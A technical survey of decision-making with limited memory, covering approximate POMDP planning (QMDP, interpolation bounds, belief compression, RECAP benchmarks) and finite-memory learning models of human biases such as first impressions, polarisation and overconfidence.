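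The threshold question remains undecidable even for agents with finite memory, because the proofs already concern finite sequences of actions, which such an agent can carry out. However, Chatterjee and colleagues show that restricting agents to finite memory helps with some questions about certainty. One is whether an agent can ensure, with probability 1, that after some point it never enters a bad state again. This is undecidable if memory is unlimited but decidable if it is finite, though deciding it can take exponential time. If any finite amount of memory is enough, six bits per hidden state are enough.

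If the number of memory states is fixed, there are only finitely many controllers that don't randomise. The value of each one can be found by solving a system of linear equations, with one equation for each pair of hidden state and memory state. But there are usually far too many controllers to check each one. According to Hauskrecht, finding the best one is NP-hard even when the controllers have no memory.

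### Overestimates and underestimates

An agent that can't compute the value of every belief can compute it for a few beliefs and interpolate between them. Because the value is a convex function of the belief, the interpolated value is never below the true one. Interpolating amounts to assuming that someone will tell the agent which of the stored beliefs is right.

Suppose the agent in the tiger problem stores values only for $p=0$, $0.5$ and $1$. After one growl from the left, $p=0.85$. Even if the stored values are exact, interpolation gives $0.3\times1.93+0.7\times11.45\approx8.6$, when the true value is 3.91. In practice the agent has to compute the stored values from its own interpolated estimates, so the errors feed back into them. Let $v$ be the stored value at even odds and $w$ the stored value at certainty. Then

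$v = -1+0.75\,(0.3v+0.7w)$ and $w = 10+0.75v$,

which gives $v\approx11.1$ and $w\approx18.4$. The agent expects almost six times as much from even odds as it can really get.

The agent still acts optimally. After one growl, it estimates that listening is worth 11.1 and opening the right-hand door 1.9, so it listens. Once one side leads by two growls, it estimates 15.0 for opening the door and 12.4 for listening, so it opens the door. The estimates are all too high, but they rank the actions correctly.

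Planning from policies that the agent could carry out has the opposite bias. No policy can earn more than the best one, so the value of any fixed policy, or the highest value in a set of them, can only underestimate the optimal value. In the tiger problem, always listening has a value of −4. An agent that chooses each action as if it will only listen afterwards opens the right-hand door if $110p-100-3>-4$, which means $p>0.9$. It therefore waits until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, and earns 1.93, although it expects −4.

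Hauskrecht proves that an agent that looks one step ahead in this way never does worse than the policy it started from. On average, it therefore gets at least what it expects. An agent that plans by interpolation gets, on average, no more than it expects, and usually less. Its expectations are systematically biased, but the tiger problem shows that this need not affect its choices.

If the two kinds of estimate never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, an agent that looks one step ahead using either one loses at most $\varepsilon(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. This bound can be very loose. In the tiger problem, the estimates differ by up to 22.4, so the bound is 112, but the actual loss is zero.

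Hauskrecht's experiments support the same conclusion. He tested many approximations on a maze with 20 rooms, six actions and eight observations, which was too complex for the exact methods of the time. Choosing the stored beliefs more carefully made the interpolated values much more accurate, but two simpler methods, described in the next part, still chose better actions with less accurate values. He attributes this to the shape of the estimates, since an agent's choices depend mainly on differences between values. He warns against ranking the methods by their results on one maze.

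If an agent gives each belief the value of the nearest stored belief, or fits a smooth curve to the stored values, the result can be too high or too low, and the direction of the error is not predictable.

### QMDP and the value of information

A popular shortcut, QMDP, assumes that the agent will know the hidden state after its next action. The agent first solves the problem as if the state were always visible. This gives $Q(s,a)$, the total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards with full knowledge. It then chooses the action with the highest average under its current belief:

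$\max_a\,\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$.

In the tiger problem, an agent that always knew where the tiger was would earn 10 at every step, a discounted total of 40. Listening now and knowing the tiger's location from the next step on is worth $-1+0.75\times40=29$. Opening a door now is worth 40 if it is the right door and −70 if it isn't. Future rewards add the same 30 to the value of every action, so the agent compares only immediate rewards. It opens the right-hand door when $p$ is above 0.9, which again means a lead of two growls.

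So QMDP gives the optimal policy here, but partly by luck. The agent listens because QMDP assumes it will learn the state whatever it does, and listening has the smallest penalty until then. If the agent can also wait, which has a reward of −0.5 and reveals nothing, QMDP assigns waiting a value of 29.5. The agent therefore waits forever and earns −2 in total, when listening would have earned it 1.93.

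A less drastic change also exposes the problem. If listening is 65% accurate, the best policy waits for a lead of five growls. QMDP ignores the accuracy of listening, so the agent still opens a door as soon as it is more than 90% sure, which now takes a lead of four. It earns −3.68 on average, compared with −3.57 for the best policy. The loss is small, but it comes from a bias toward gathering too little information.

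Hauskrecht notes that in some problems an agent using QMDP never chooses an action whose only purpose is to gather information, but that this isn't true in general. Such an action can still look best if its penalty is small, as in the original tiger problem.

Hauskrecht's own "fast informed bound" assumes less, namely that after each action the agent learns which state it was in before that action, but not where the action led. In the tiger problem, the agent therefore doesn't know where the tiger is at the start of a new game. This makes opening a door less attractive, so the agent waits until it is more than 94% sure. With this threshold, it chooses optimally at both levels of listening accuracy. The table compares the methods' estimates of the value at even odds when listening is 85% accurate.

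| Assumption | Estimated value at even odds |
|---|---|
| The state is visible from the start | 40 |
| The state is visible after the next action (QMDP) | 29 |
| The agent learns each state one step late (fast informed bound) | 14.9 |
| Interpolation between three stored beliefs is correct | 11.1 |
| None (exact value) | 1.93 |
| The agent will always listen | −4 |

A robot can fail to reach its goal if its planner ignores uncertainty about its position. *Finding Approximate POMDP Solutions Through Belief Compression* (Roy, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) describes a robot that has to cross a retirement home with sensors that reach only two metres. A conventional planner, which uses a single best guess of the robot's position, sends it along the shortest route through open space. With no walls in range, the robot loses track of its position and wrongly concludes that it has reached the goal. A planner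 that accounts for the whole belief sends it along the walls, a longer route that keeps its position estimate accurate.

### Compressing beliefs for planning

The map of the retirement home covers about 54 by 38 metres in ten-centimetre cells, so a belief about the robot's position assigns probabilities to some 200,000 cells. The beliefs that arise in practice are much simpler, because the robot is usually fairly sure that it is in one small area, and only the location and size of that area change. Roy and colleagues argue that such beliefs lie near a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible beliefs, so an agent can plan using only the beliefs on that surface. Its plans may be poor for beliefs far from the surface, but this hardly matters if those beliefs almost never occur.

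One of their test problems shows how large the reduction can be. A robot is in one of two circular corridors with 100 positions each, so a belief has 199 free numbers. Because of the form of the noise, the belief about the position within each corridor always has a fixed bell-like shape, so at most five numbers describe any belief: a centre and a spread for each corridor, and the probability of being in the first one.

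A standard way to find such a surface is principal components analysis (PCA), which approximates each belief by a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns. It minimises the squared difference between the original and reconstructed probabilities. Roy and colleagues point out that this is the wrong measure of distance for choosing good actions. For example, it treats two narrow bell curves that don't overlap as equally distant whether their centres are one metre or fifty metres apart.

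They use exponential-family PCA instead, which changes the measure of error to suit probabilities. Roughly speaking, the weighted sum now approximates the logarithm of the belief, so reconstructed probabilities can never be negative. This works well for moving bell curves because the logarithm of a bell curve along a corridor has the form $a+bx+cx^2$. Three patterns (a constant, $x$ and $x^2$) therefore reproduce every such curve exactly, wherever its centre is. No small set of patterns can do this if the weighted sum approximates the probabilities directly.

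The value is convex in the belief but not necessarily in the method's compressed coordinates, so planning algorithms that rely on convexity no longer work. For the same reason, an agent that interpolates between compressed beliefs cannot be sure that its errors are overestimates.

Value-directed compression, which Pascal Poupart and Craig Boutilier introduced in 2002, starts from the rewards instead of the beliefs. It first takes the expected immediate reward of each action, which is a weighted sum of the belief's probabilities. It then adds the other weighted sums the agent needs to predict these rewards one step later, for every action and observation, and repeats this for the added sums until no new ones are needed. The agent can compute the expected reward of every plan from the resulting numbers. If the tiger's colour affected neither the growls nor the payoffs, the method would discard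 it.

Approximate information states, which Subramanian, Sinha, Seraj and Mahajan set out in 2022, don't require the stored numbers to come from a belief at all. They relax Sinha and Mahajan's two conditions from the first section, allowing errors of up to $\varepsilon$ in the expected reward and $\delta$ in the distribution of the next memory state. An agent that plans with such a memory loses at most

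$\dfrac{2(\varepsilon+\gamma L\delta)}{1-\gamma}$,

where $L$ measures how strongly the estimated value depends on the memory state. The agent can learn such a memory from experience, because both conditions concern things it can observe or compute.

Most of these methods reduce how many numbers the agent stores, but the agent still has to round those numbers, as it does with the Kalman filter's mean.

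### Preserving the belief or preserving the decision

One bit was enough to bet on the hidden state of the Cantor process, and it is also enough to choose the next action in Krishnamurthy's two-action problems, where the best action switches only once as the belief rises.

That bit isn't usually enough for later choices. In the tiger problem, an agent should listen whether the lead is zero or one. If it remembers only that listening was right, it can't tell whether the next growl will bring the lead to one or to two. Its memory has to distinguish these beliefs, even though the best action is the same for both, because after the same observation the best actions could soon differ. Two bits are enough, with one memory state each for no lead, a lead on the left, a lead on the right, and a new game in which the agent hasn't yet listened.

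How close two beliefs are is a poor guide to whether the memory has to separate them. With one action left, beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 call for the same action, while 0.89 and 0.91 call for different ones. But confusing 0.89 with 0.91 lowers the expected reward by at most about 1.1, because both are close to the threshold of 0.9. Losing a distinction does much harm only if the wrong action is much worse than the right one.

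### A lower bound on the loss

Kutay and colleagues turn this idea into a lower bound on what any controller with $B$ bits of memory must lose. They sort some of the possible beliefs at a given time $t$ into $N$ groups. For each current observation, every group must have its own best action, different from those of the other groups, and any other action must lose at least $\eta$. Beliefs for which the choice is unclear or unimportant stay outside the groups. Kutay and colleagues call such a grouping a decision witness. They prove that

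loss $\ge \gamma^t \times \eta \times P \times \max\!\left(0,\ \dfrac{H-I-1}{\log_2 N}\right)$.

The action gap $\eta$ is the smallest loss from taking a wrong action. In the tiger problem, an agent that has heard two more growls from one door than from the other loses about 1.9 by listening again instead of opening the quieter door, so the gap is at most about 1.9 for any grouping that includes these beliefs.

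The frequency $P$ is the probability that the belief belongs to one of the groups at time $t$, so a distinction that matters greatly but almost never arises adds little to the bound. $P$ can depend on the controller, which may avoid situations where it would need a better memory. A bound for all controllers must therefore use the lowest value of the whole expression that any of them can reach.

The last factor measures the remaining uncertainty. $H$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about which group the belief belongs to once the agent has seen the current observation. If the observation identifies the group, $H$ is zero and the agent needs no memory. $I$ is the largest part of this uncertainty that a memory of $B$ bits can remove. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the minimum error rate that the remaining uncertainty implies, and it is also the source of the subtracted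 1.

The 1 in the bound makes it weak for small problems. If $N$ is at most $2^{B+1}$, the memory can narrow the possibilities to two groups, so at most one bit of uncertainty remains and the bound is zero. Since each group needs its own action, the bound can be positive only if the agent has more than $2^{B+1}$ actions. With two actions, the bound is always zero, even if the agent loses reward by forgetting.

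### Tracking a position with too few bits

Kutay and colleagues also give an example in which a sharper version of the argument yields the exact loss. An object moves around a ring of $K$ places, shifting by a small random amount at each step. With probability $q$, a beacon reveals the object's exact position. Otherwise, the agent learns only how far the object has just moved. The first reading always comes from the beacon. The agent earns 1 whenever it names the correct place.

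An agent with full memory adds each move to the last known position and is never wrong. With $\gamma=0.9$ it earns a total of 10. An agent with $B$ bits has at most $2^B$ memory states for $K$ equally likely positions. When it learns only the latest move, it can therefore be right with probability at most $2^B/K$. Adding up the losses over all steps after the first gives

$\dfrac{\gamma(1-q)}{1-\gamma}\left(1-\dfrac{2^B}{K}\right)$.

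With 16 places, three bits of memory, and a beacon reading half the time, the loss is $4.5\times0.5=2.25$ out of 10. The general bound from Fano's inequality is zero here, because $H=4$ and $I=3$, so counting the memory states directly works better.

This loss is exact if $2^B$ divides $K$, because a simple controller achieves it. With 16 places and three bits, the controller stores the remainder when the position is divided by eight, so places 3 and 11 share a memory state. When the object moves two places, the controller can update the remainder exactly, from 3 to 5. It then guesses one of the two places with that remainder and is right half the time.

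If the memory stored the approximate location instead, the controller would have to discard more information when the object moved. For example, if places 2 and 3 shared a memory state, an object that moved one place from there would be at 3 or 4, which belong to different pairs. Storing the remainder avoids this problem, but half the guesses are on the opposite side of the ring from the object. The remainder is ideal when only exact answers count, but it would be a poor choice if near misses earned partial credit.

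The value of extra memory also follows an unusual pattern here. With 16 places, the loss falls as follows.

| Bits of memory | Loss out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.22 |
| 1 | 3.94 |
| 2 | 3.38 |
| 3 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0 |

Each bit saves twice as much as the one before, so the last saves more than the first three together. When an agent rounds a belief in a model where old errors fade on their own, each extra bit instead improves its accuracy by less than the one before. Here the agent must remember one of 16 equally likely positions, and an old error fades only when the agent gets a new beacon reading.

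If the sensor sometimes gives no reading, the formula is no longer exact. Kutay and colleagues instead give lower and upper bounds, which converge as missing readings become rare.

### RECAP

RECAP is Kutay and colleagues' method for choosing what a small memory should keep. It stores a list of up to $2^B$ representative beliefs, and the memory state is the index of one belief in the list. When an observation arrives, the agent updates that belief by Bayes' rule, chooses an action, predicts the next belief, and stores the index of the listed belief closest to the prediction.

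To build the list, RECAP simulates the environment and collects the beliefs that arise. It starts with a set of beliefs that are far apart, then tries replacing them one at a time and keeps every change that improves the set's score. The score penalises the distance between the simulated beliefs and their closest entries (weight 0.2), the error after a further cycle of updating and storing (weight 0.3), and the reward lost when an entry leads to a different action from the original belief (weight 0.5).

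Kutay and colleagues also prove an upper bound on RECAP's loss, but it doesn't apply to the settings in their experiments. Before each use of Bayes' rule, RECAP mixes a little of a fixed distribution into the stored belief, so that it never rules out an observation that can occur. The bound holds only if the discount factor is small enough to offset the errors that Bayes' rule can magnify. With the 2% mixture used in the experiments, the discount factor would have to be below about 0.01, which would give almost no weight to rewards after the next one.

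The evidence for RECAP therefore comes from its results on 11 standard test problems. The table gives the average discounted reward over 3,000 simulated runs. All methods except the one in the last column have the same amount of memory, and every method that stores beliefs uses the same planner.

| Problem | Bits | RECAP | Best other method | Window of recent observations | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
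| paint | 2 | 3.30 | 3.30 | 0.41 | 3.30 |
| marking | 2 | 2.73 | 2.58 | 2.56 | 2.75 |
| saci_s12 | 2 | 14.65 | 14.65 | −4.22 | 14.65 |
| line4_2goals | 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| shuttle | 3 | 32.94 | 28.23 | 0.00 | 32.94 |
| network | 3 | 272.62 | 275.60 | −108.57 | 290.10 |
| 1d_noisy | 3 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| query_s2 | 3 | 355.80 | 355.43 | 247.24 | 356.43 |
| mini_hall2 | 4 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 0.19 | 2.72 |
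| 4x4 | 4 | 3.71 | 1.48 | 0.61 | 3.73 |
| 4x5x2 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.08 |

RECAP has the best result, or shares it, on nine of the 11 problems. Four of these are ties, and on saci_s12 every method that stores beliefs does as well as the exact belief. The differences on network and query_s2 are too small to mean much because rewards vary so widely between runs. RECAP is clearly better on marking, shuttle, 4x4 and 4x5x2, and clearly worse on 1d_noisy, where a method that groups beliefs by the estimated values of their actions matches the exact belief.

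The gains are largest in problems where the current observation reveals little about the agent's location. On 4x4, a list chosen only to stay close to the simulated beliefs earns 0.54, while RECAP's list earns 3.71. Both lists have 16 entries and use the same planner, so the difference comes from which beliefs they distinguish.

The window does badly on many of these problems because it fills its memory with the latest observations, whether or not they matter. A counter can do better, as in the tiger problem. Kutay and colleagues construct a case in which an agent acts optimally if it uses its $B$ bits to count positive readings, but not if it uses them to store the last $B$ readings.

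On 4x5x2, RECAP earns six times as much as the next-best method but less than a third of what the planner earns with the exact belief. The experiments don't show whether four bits, or 16 memory states, are too few for this problem or whether a better choice of 16 states would be enough to match the exact belief.

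## The best finite memory for a fixed fact

Suppose the regime in the alarm model never switches, so the agent only has to learn which of two things is true. A full-memory Bayesian counts how many more alarms than silences it has heard and eventually becomes almost certain. The count has no upper limit, so an agent with finite memory has to cap it. The best way to do so produces behaviour that looks like several well-known biases in human judgement.

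### One fact, many signals and N memory states

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how well an agent with finite memory can learn a fixed fact. In the simplest case, the fact is H or L with equal probability. At each step the agent gets a signal, $h$ or $l$, that matches the fact with probability $\rho$. The agent has $N$ memory states and chooses the next one based on the current state and the signal, using a rule that may include random steps but does not change over time. It wants to guess the fact correctly as often as possible in the long run.

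Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, adds an ending. Before each signal, the process stops with a small probability $\eta$, and the agent then makes a single guess. As $\eta$ approaches zero, the best possible success rate approaches the long-run limit that Hellman and Cover found:

$\dfrac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\right)^{N-1}}$.

The table gives this rate for $\rho = 0.6$. The last column is for an agent that ignores all further evidence once it reaches its most confident memory state.

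| Memory states | Best success rate | Success rate if the agent never leaves an extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.692 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 7 | 0.919 | 0.771 |
| 9 | 0.962 | 0.835 |

The success rate of a Bayesian who remembers every signal approaches 1. An agent with finite memory always falls short of this, but the gap shrinks quickly as memory grows. With three bits, or eight memory states, the best agent is right 94.5% of the time. An agent that uses the same three bits to store the last three signals and follows the majority is right only 64.8% of the time.

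Hellman and Cover's formula also covers unequal prior probabilities. Let $q$ be the prior probability of H and let $g = (\rho/(1-\rho))^2$. The lowest possible error rate is

$\dfrac{2\sqrt{q(1-q)\,g^{N-1}}-1}{g^{N-1}-1}$,

provided that $g^{N-1}$ is at least as large as the prior odds in favour of the likelier fact. Otherwise the memory is useless, because no memory state can ever hold enough evidence to overturn the prior. For example, if H has a prior probability of 95% and $\rho = 0.6$, an agent with four memory states can do no better than always guess H. A fifth memory state reduces its error rate only from 5% to 4.9%.

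These limits depend on the agent having no clock. If its rule may change over time, four memory states are enough to make the chance of error approach zero, but keeping track of the time takes unlimited memory.

### Why the agent rarely leaves an extreme

Wilson describes the best rule when $\eta$ is small. The memory states form a row from 1 to $N$, and the agent starts in the middle. It moves up one place after $h$ and down one place after $l$. At either end, it moves back after a contrary signal only with a small probability $\delta$.

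Three memory states are enough to see why. Suppose H is true, and let $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $\mu_3$ be the long-run shares of time in each memory state. Moves from 2 to 3 must be as frequent as moves from 3 to 2, and likewise for 1 and 2, so

$\mu_2\,\rho = \mu_3\,\delta(1-\rho)$ and $\mu_2(1-\rho) = \mu_1\,\delta\rho$.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives $\mu_3/\mu_1 = (\rho/(1-\rho))^2$, which is 2.25 when $\rho = 0.6$. This ratio is the same for every positive $\delta$. A smaller $\delta$ only reduces the time the agent spends in the middle, where it knows nothing and is right half the time. The success rate therefore rises from 0.632 at $\delta = 1$ to 0.684 at $\delta = 0.1$, and approaches 0.692 as $\delta$ approaches zero.

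If $\delta$ is exactly zero, the success rate drops to 0.6, because the first signal then determines the agent's answer. The agent can always improve on a positive $\delta$ by choosing a smaller positive one, so Hellman and Cover's problem has no best rule in general.

In Wilson's version there is a best $\delta$, because an agent that leaves its extremes too rarely may run out of time before it corrects an early mistake. Time spent in the middle lowers the success rate by an amount proportional to $\delta$, and uncorrected mistakes lower it by an amount proportional to $\eta/\delta$. The total loss is smallest when $\delta$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta}$. *Strategic Learning with Asymmetric Rationality* (Liu and Miao, 2025) gives the same order of magnitude for Wilson's rule. If the process has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending at each step, the best three-state agent acts on about 1.4% of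 contrary signals and succeeds 69% of the time. It is right more often than not because contrary signals are more common when it is wrong, so it stays in the wrong extreme for about 118 signals on average, compared with about 177 in the correct one.

With more memory states, an agent in state $i$ has the same belief as if it remembered $i-1$ high signals and $N-i$ low ones. For five states and $\rho = 0.6$, the probabilities of H in states 1 to 5 are 0.165, 0.308, 0.5, 0.692 and 0.835. An agent that is nearly always in state 1 or state 5 therefore succeeds about 83.5% of the time.

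If signals vary in strength, the agent ignores all but the strongest signal on each side. It makes nearly all its guesses from the extreme memory states, so those states should be as informative as possible, and requiring the strongest evidence to reach them makes them so. If the agent also responded to weak signals, they would move it just as far as strong ones, and its memory state would be less informative. This rule would be bad with few signals left before the guess, but with many left the agent has time to wait for strong ones.

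The agent also needs a source of randomness to act on only some contrary signals. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, show that for any memory size there are problems in which every deterministic rule does hardly better than guessing, while a randomised rule with two memory states is almost always right. But Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, proves that for any given problem, a deterministic agent with a fixed number of extra bits always does better than the best randomised agent. Randomisation therefore matters little when the memory is large.

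### First impressions, polarisation and confidence

Suppose the three-state agent hears one high signal and then two low ones. The first signal moves it to the upper extreme, and it almost certainly ignores the other two, so it gives H a probability of 0.69. If the same signals arrive in the order low, low, high, it ends up at the lower extreme and gives H a probability of 0.31. A full-memory Bayesian gives H a probability of 0.4 in both cases, because the order of the signals doesn't matter when the fact never changes.

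Early signals therefore have too much influence at first, but Wilson proves that late signals have more influence than early ones in the long run. After enough signals, the agent has left its first extreme and its starting point no longer matters, while the most recent signals can still move it.

The same rule produces a form of confirmation bias. An agent at an extreme hardly responds to evidence against its view, even though the view is far from certain. A Bayesian also becomes unresponsive eventually, but only when almost certain. In Wilson's model, confirming and contrary signals both usually leave an extreme belief where it was. The model therefore explains why people may fail to change their minds, but not why they would count opposing evidence in their own favour.

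Polarisation occurs when two people see the same evidence and their beliefs move further apart. In Wilson's example, two agents have four memory states each. One starts in state 2 and the other in state 3, and both see the signals low, high, high. The low signal takes the first agent to state 1, where it almost certainly stays. The second agent drops to state 2, then climbs to state 4. With $\rho = 0.6$, the first agent's probability of H falls from 0.4 to 0.23, and the second's rises from 0.6 to 0.77. Two Bayesians with the same starting beliefs would both move up, to 0.5 and 0.69.

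Two agents can move further apart even when the evidence is perfectly balanced. Wilson considers two agents with five memory states who start in states 2 and 4 and read two high and two low reports. The gap between them widens in all six possible orders. In two of them, such as low, high, high, low, both agents become more extreme. In the other four, one agent becomes more extreme and the other returns to where it started.

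Both agents will eventually leave their extremes, but they need not come to agree. If two three-state agents with $\rho = 0.6$ watch the same signals for a long time, and each decides independently which contrary signals to act on, they are at opposite extremes about 43% of the time.

The agent's confidence also differs from a Bayesian's. After one signal, the three-state agent is 69% sure of its view, while the Bayesian is 60% sure. In general, each step along the row changes the agent's odds by as much as two signals should. After a long sequence, though, the agent is too cautious. If 120 of 200 signals are high, the Bayesian's odds are more than ten million to one, but the three-state agent is still at most 69% sure.

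All these patterns deviate from what a Bayesian with full memory would do, but they follow from the best rule for an agent with this much memory. Right after the first signal, the agent is 69% sure but correct only 60% of the time, so it is overconfident. If the process has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending at each step, the agent is correct about 65% of the time after 100 signals and 69% after 500. From then on its confidence matches its success rate, even though a Bayesian with full memory would be far more certain.

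The agent is overconfident early on because it doesn't know how long it has been listening. Being in an extreme memory state is weak evidence after one signal and stronger evidence after thousands, but the agent can't distinguish these histories once they lead to the same state. Its 69% is the average over those histories, so it is correct when averaged over all the times at which the process may end. The agent can't predict the direction of its error after one signal, though an observer who knows that only one has arrived can.

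### Choosing when to stop and where to look

Wilson's agent can't choose when to guess. Chatterjee and Hu (2021), in *Learning with Limited Memory*, study an agent that can stop at any time but prefers to be right sooner. If high and low signals are equally strong, as in the tiger problem, a finite counter can match a Bayesian. A finite memory can also do so if the signals' strengths, measured in log-odds, are in a simple ratio, such as when one high signal cancels two low ones.

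If the signals' strengths are nearly but not exactly equal, the exact belief almost never returns to an earlier value, and no finite memory can track it. Chatterjee and Hu show that the best finite rule may treat the signals as exactly equal, even when more memory states are available. They call this stickiness, because the rule stays the same when the problem changes slightly. The resulting beliefs are biased compared with a Bayesian's, because the rule cancels signals that should not quite cancel.

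They also find information stickiness, where the agent sometimes doesn't respond to an informative signal. Suppose a low signal proves that L is true, while each high signal only makes H somewhat more likely. A Bayesian counts high signals and guesses H after, say, twenty. An agent that can't count to twenty can instead guess H with probability 1/20 after each high signal. It waits about as long on average, although it sometimes guesses far too early. If the agent is patient enough, even one memory state used this way can bring its payoff arbitrarily close to the Bayesian's.

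Someone else may control when the evidence stops. In Liu and Miao's model, a sender wants the agent to guess H, whatever the truth. The sender can't fake signals but can see the agent's memory state and stop the signals at any time. Wilson's agent is completely exploitable here because it eventually visits every memory state. The sender waits until the agent reaches a state where it would guess H, then stops the signals.

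The agent can protect itself by never leaving an extreme, and by guessing L if the signals stop before it reaches one. To avoid committing too early, it enters an extreme only with a small probability, even when the right signal arrives. Liu and Miao prove that an agent protected this way does exactly as well as an agent with one fewer memory state does when nobody manipulates the evidence. With five memory states, equal priors and $\rho = 0.6$, the success rate falls from 0.835 to 0.771, the rate that four states can achieve without manipulation. Ignoring signals after reaching an extreme lowers the success rate much more in the ordinary problem, where the five-state agent in the table falls to 0.692 because it also commits too quickly.

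An agent may also choose which sources to consult. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) argue in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* that consulting sources that lean towards one's current view can save memory. Their agent has to decide between two hypotheses and can consult any of a continuous range of sources, each of which gives a positive or negative outcome. As the agent becomes surer of one hypothesis, the best source moves closer to one that would always give a positive outcome if that hypothesis were true.

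If the agent always chooses the best source, its belief depends only on the latest outcome and the number of outcomes so far. In one example, an agent that starts at even odds gives the favoured hypothesis a probability of 0.936 after nine outcomes. A tenth outcome that agrees raises this to 0.946, and one that disagrees lowers it to 0.054. The agent doesn't need to record the earlier outcomes separately because they have already determined which source to consult.

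Brody and colleagues' agent does almost the opposite of Wilson's. It favours a source that rarely contradicts its view, but a contradiction is then strong enough to reverse that view completely. The agent is still fully Bayesian and its beliefs are unbiased. The saving is smaller than it seems, because the agent needs to know how many outcomes it has had in order to choose the next source. The result relies on quantum probability to describe the sources, and assumes that the agent can choose freely among them and that none is deceptive. Brody and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias can be harmful if some sources are designed to mislead.

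### More hypotheses than the memory can separate

With two hypotheses, an agent that can learn anything useful always considers both. Leung (2026), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, shows that with three or more, an agent may do best by never guessing some of them, whatever evidence it sees.

Suppose there are three equally likely hypotheses, three memory states and three signals. Each signal is twice as likely under its own hypothesis as under either of the others. The agent can guess the hypothesis that matches the latest signal, which is right half the time. Or it can ignore the third hypothesis and use all three memory states to decide between the first two, as Wilson's agent would.

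| True hypothesis | Success rate when guessing all three | Success rate when ignoring the third |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Ignoring one hypothesis is better than following the latest signal whenever each signal is less than three times as likely under its own hypothesis as under another. When signals are weak, the agent loses little by ignoring the third hypothesis, because it would often have guessed wrong anyway.

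Leung extends the comparison to larger problems with as many memory states as hypotheses. He considers rules that treat equally every hypothesis they don't ignore. With four hypotheses, the best such rule ignores at least one if signals are up to about 2.7 times as likely under their own hypothesis as under the others. With eight, the limit is about 6.7. If the hypotheses differ, the agent tends to ignore those that are unlikely or unimportant, or one of two that are hard to tell apart. With enough memory for each hypothesis, the best rules ignore none.

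Leung compares this behaviour to persistent overconfidence. Someone judging a team's results might learn only about a teammate's ability and never conclude that their own is low. The agent guesses like someone who is certain of their own ability, but its beliefs can be quite different. In the three-hypothesis example, the ignored hypothesis keeps its prior probability of 1/3 in both extreme memory states, which matches how often it is actually true. The agent never guesses it because another hypothesis always has a higher probability. The agent's guesses are systematically biased relative to those of a full-memory Bayesian, but its beliefs need not be false.

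Agents that ignore different hypotheses can also disagree forever. Leung proves that this can happen even when they have the same priors, goals and signals, and differ only in memory. For example, suppose three hypotheses have prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high signal has a probability of 0.5 under the first, 0.9 under the second and 0.1 under the third. An agent with one memory state can't learn anything, so it always guesses the first and is right 40% of the time. An agent with two memory states does best by guessing the second after a high signal and the third after a low one, and is right 54% of the time.

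These two agents never make the same guess, however many signals they see, even though both always give the first hypothesis a probability of 0.4. They disagree because the second agent can learn enough about the other two hypotheses to make one of them a better guess. Their disagreement is permanent, whereas in Wilson's model disagreement between two agents comes and goes as they leave their extreme memory states.

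Leung shows that if memory grows no faster than the number of hypotheses, the agent ends up ignoring almost all of them. Its success rate approaches 0, provided that the signals never become too revealing and no small group of hypotheses has much of the prior probability. If memory grows faster than the number of hypotheses, and almost all the likely ones remain distinguishable, the success rate approaches 1.

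### Evidence from people

Wilson compares the model with a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They asked 151 students about capital punishment and selected 24 supporters and 24 opponents, who then read the same studies of whether it deters crime. Nearly all the supporters became more convinced that it does, and the opponents became more convinced that it doesn't. Wilson's example with balanced reports shows the same pattern.

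The model also fits some findings about confidence. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to distinguish European from American handwriting. Participants were right only 51% of the time but were very overconfident. On easy questions, people tended to be underconfident. Wilson's agent shows the same pattern, because even weak evidence can move it to an extreme state, and strong evidence can't move it any further.

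These results don't establish that limited memory causes first-impression bias and polarisation. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, get both from an agent with perfect memory that loses a little utility each time it reads a piece of evidence. The agent stops reading once it is confident enough that another signal isn't worth that loss. Two such agents with different starting beliefs can stop at different points in the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. A written tally of the evidence would help to separate the explanations, because it should remove the bias of someone who can't remember the signals but not of someone who doesn't think the next one is worth reading.

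Leung cites experiments in which people's errors depend on how hard the problem is. Enke and Zimmermann found that people with lower cognitive ability were more likely to treat correlated information as independent, and that making the problem extremely simple eliminated the error. Graeber found that people overlooked less when they no longer had to decipher the signals. Both results are consistent with Leung's prediction that a problem's complexity relative to the agent's ability matters, but neither shows that people use a fixed set of memory states.

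Chatterjee and Hu cite work by Ryan Oprea, and an experiment by James Banovetz and Oprea, to support modelling people as finite-state controllers. Wilson's predictions are more specific than that. A direct test of them would have to check whether people who have reached a confident view respond to a small, positive fraction of contrary signals, and whether that fraction falls when they expect a longer sequence of signals.

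### Could the agent find such a rule?

One objection is that these agents have too little memory to count signals, yet they follow a rule that took economists many pages to derive. The objection is stronger when there are more hypotheses. Leung notes that finding the best rule is then generally intractable even for a theorist, partly because a tiny change in the rule can abruptly change its long-run performance.

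With two hypotheses, the agent follows a simple rule, taking one step for each signal and rarely leaving the ends. It has to choose $\delta$, but a rough value is good enough. If the process has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending at each step and $\rho = 0.6$, a three-state agent succeeds at least 68% of the time for any $\delta$ between 0.0015 and 0.13, compared with 69% for the best value. An agent could plausibly find a value in this wide range by trial and error, or evolution or an institution could supply one.

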